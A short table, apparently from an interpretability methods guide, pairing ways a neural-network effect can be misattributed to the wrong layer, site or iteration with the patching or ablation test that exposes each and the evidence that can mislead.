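| Displacement or false location | Test that exposes it | Evidence that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A hook acts at the wrong site | Patches with a known result | A sweep through the same faulty hook |
| A short convolution delays a write | Position sweep inside the layer | Patches between layers |
| A token controls what the state keeps | Separate patches on gate and content | Attribution with fixed coefficients |
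| Recurrent layers choose what attention retrieves | Removal paired with transplant | Removal alone |
| Several layers share a computation | Block transplant | Single-layer patches |
| Later layers or iterations compensate | Transplant, with a measurement at the next reader | Final accuracy after removal |
| A repeated layer acts at another iteration | Patches at one iteration at a time | Patches by layer name |
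| A write takes effect after the next read | Sweep over later outputs and chunk boundaries | The effect on the next token only |
| A probe finds one of several important groups | Second selection rule and difference-set ablation | Comparison with random units alone |
| A site is fragile to any change | Size-matched random changes | Ablation alone |
| A learned direction creates its own effect | Whole-activation patch at the same site | The trained patch's success rate |
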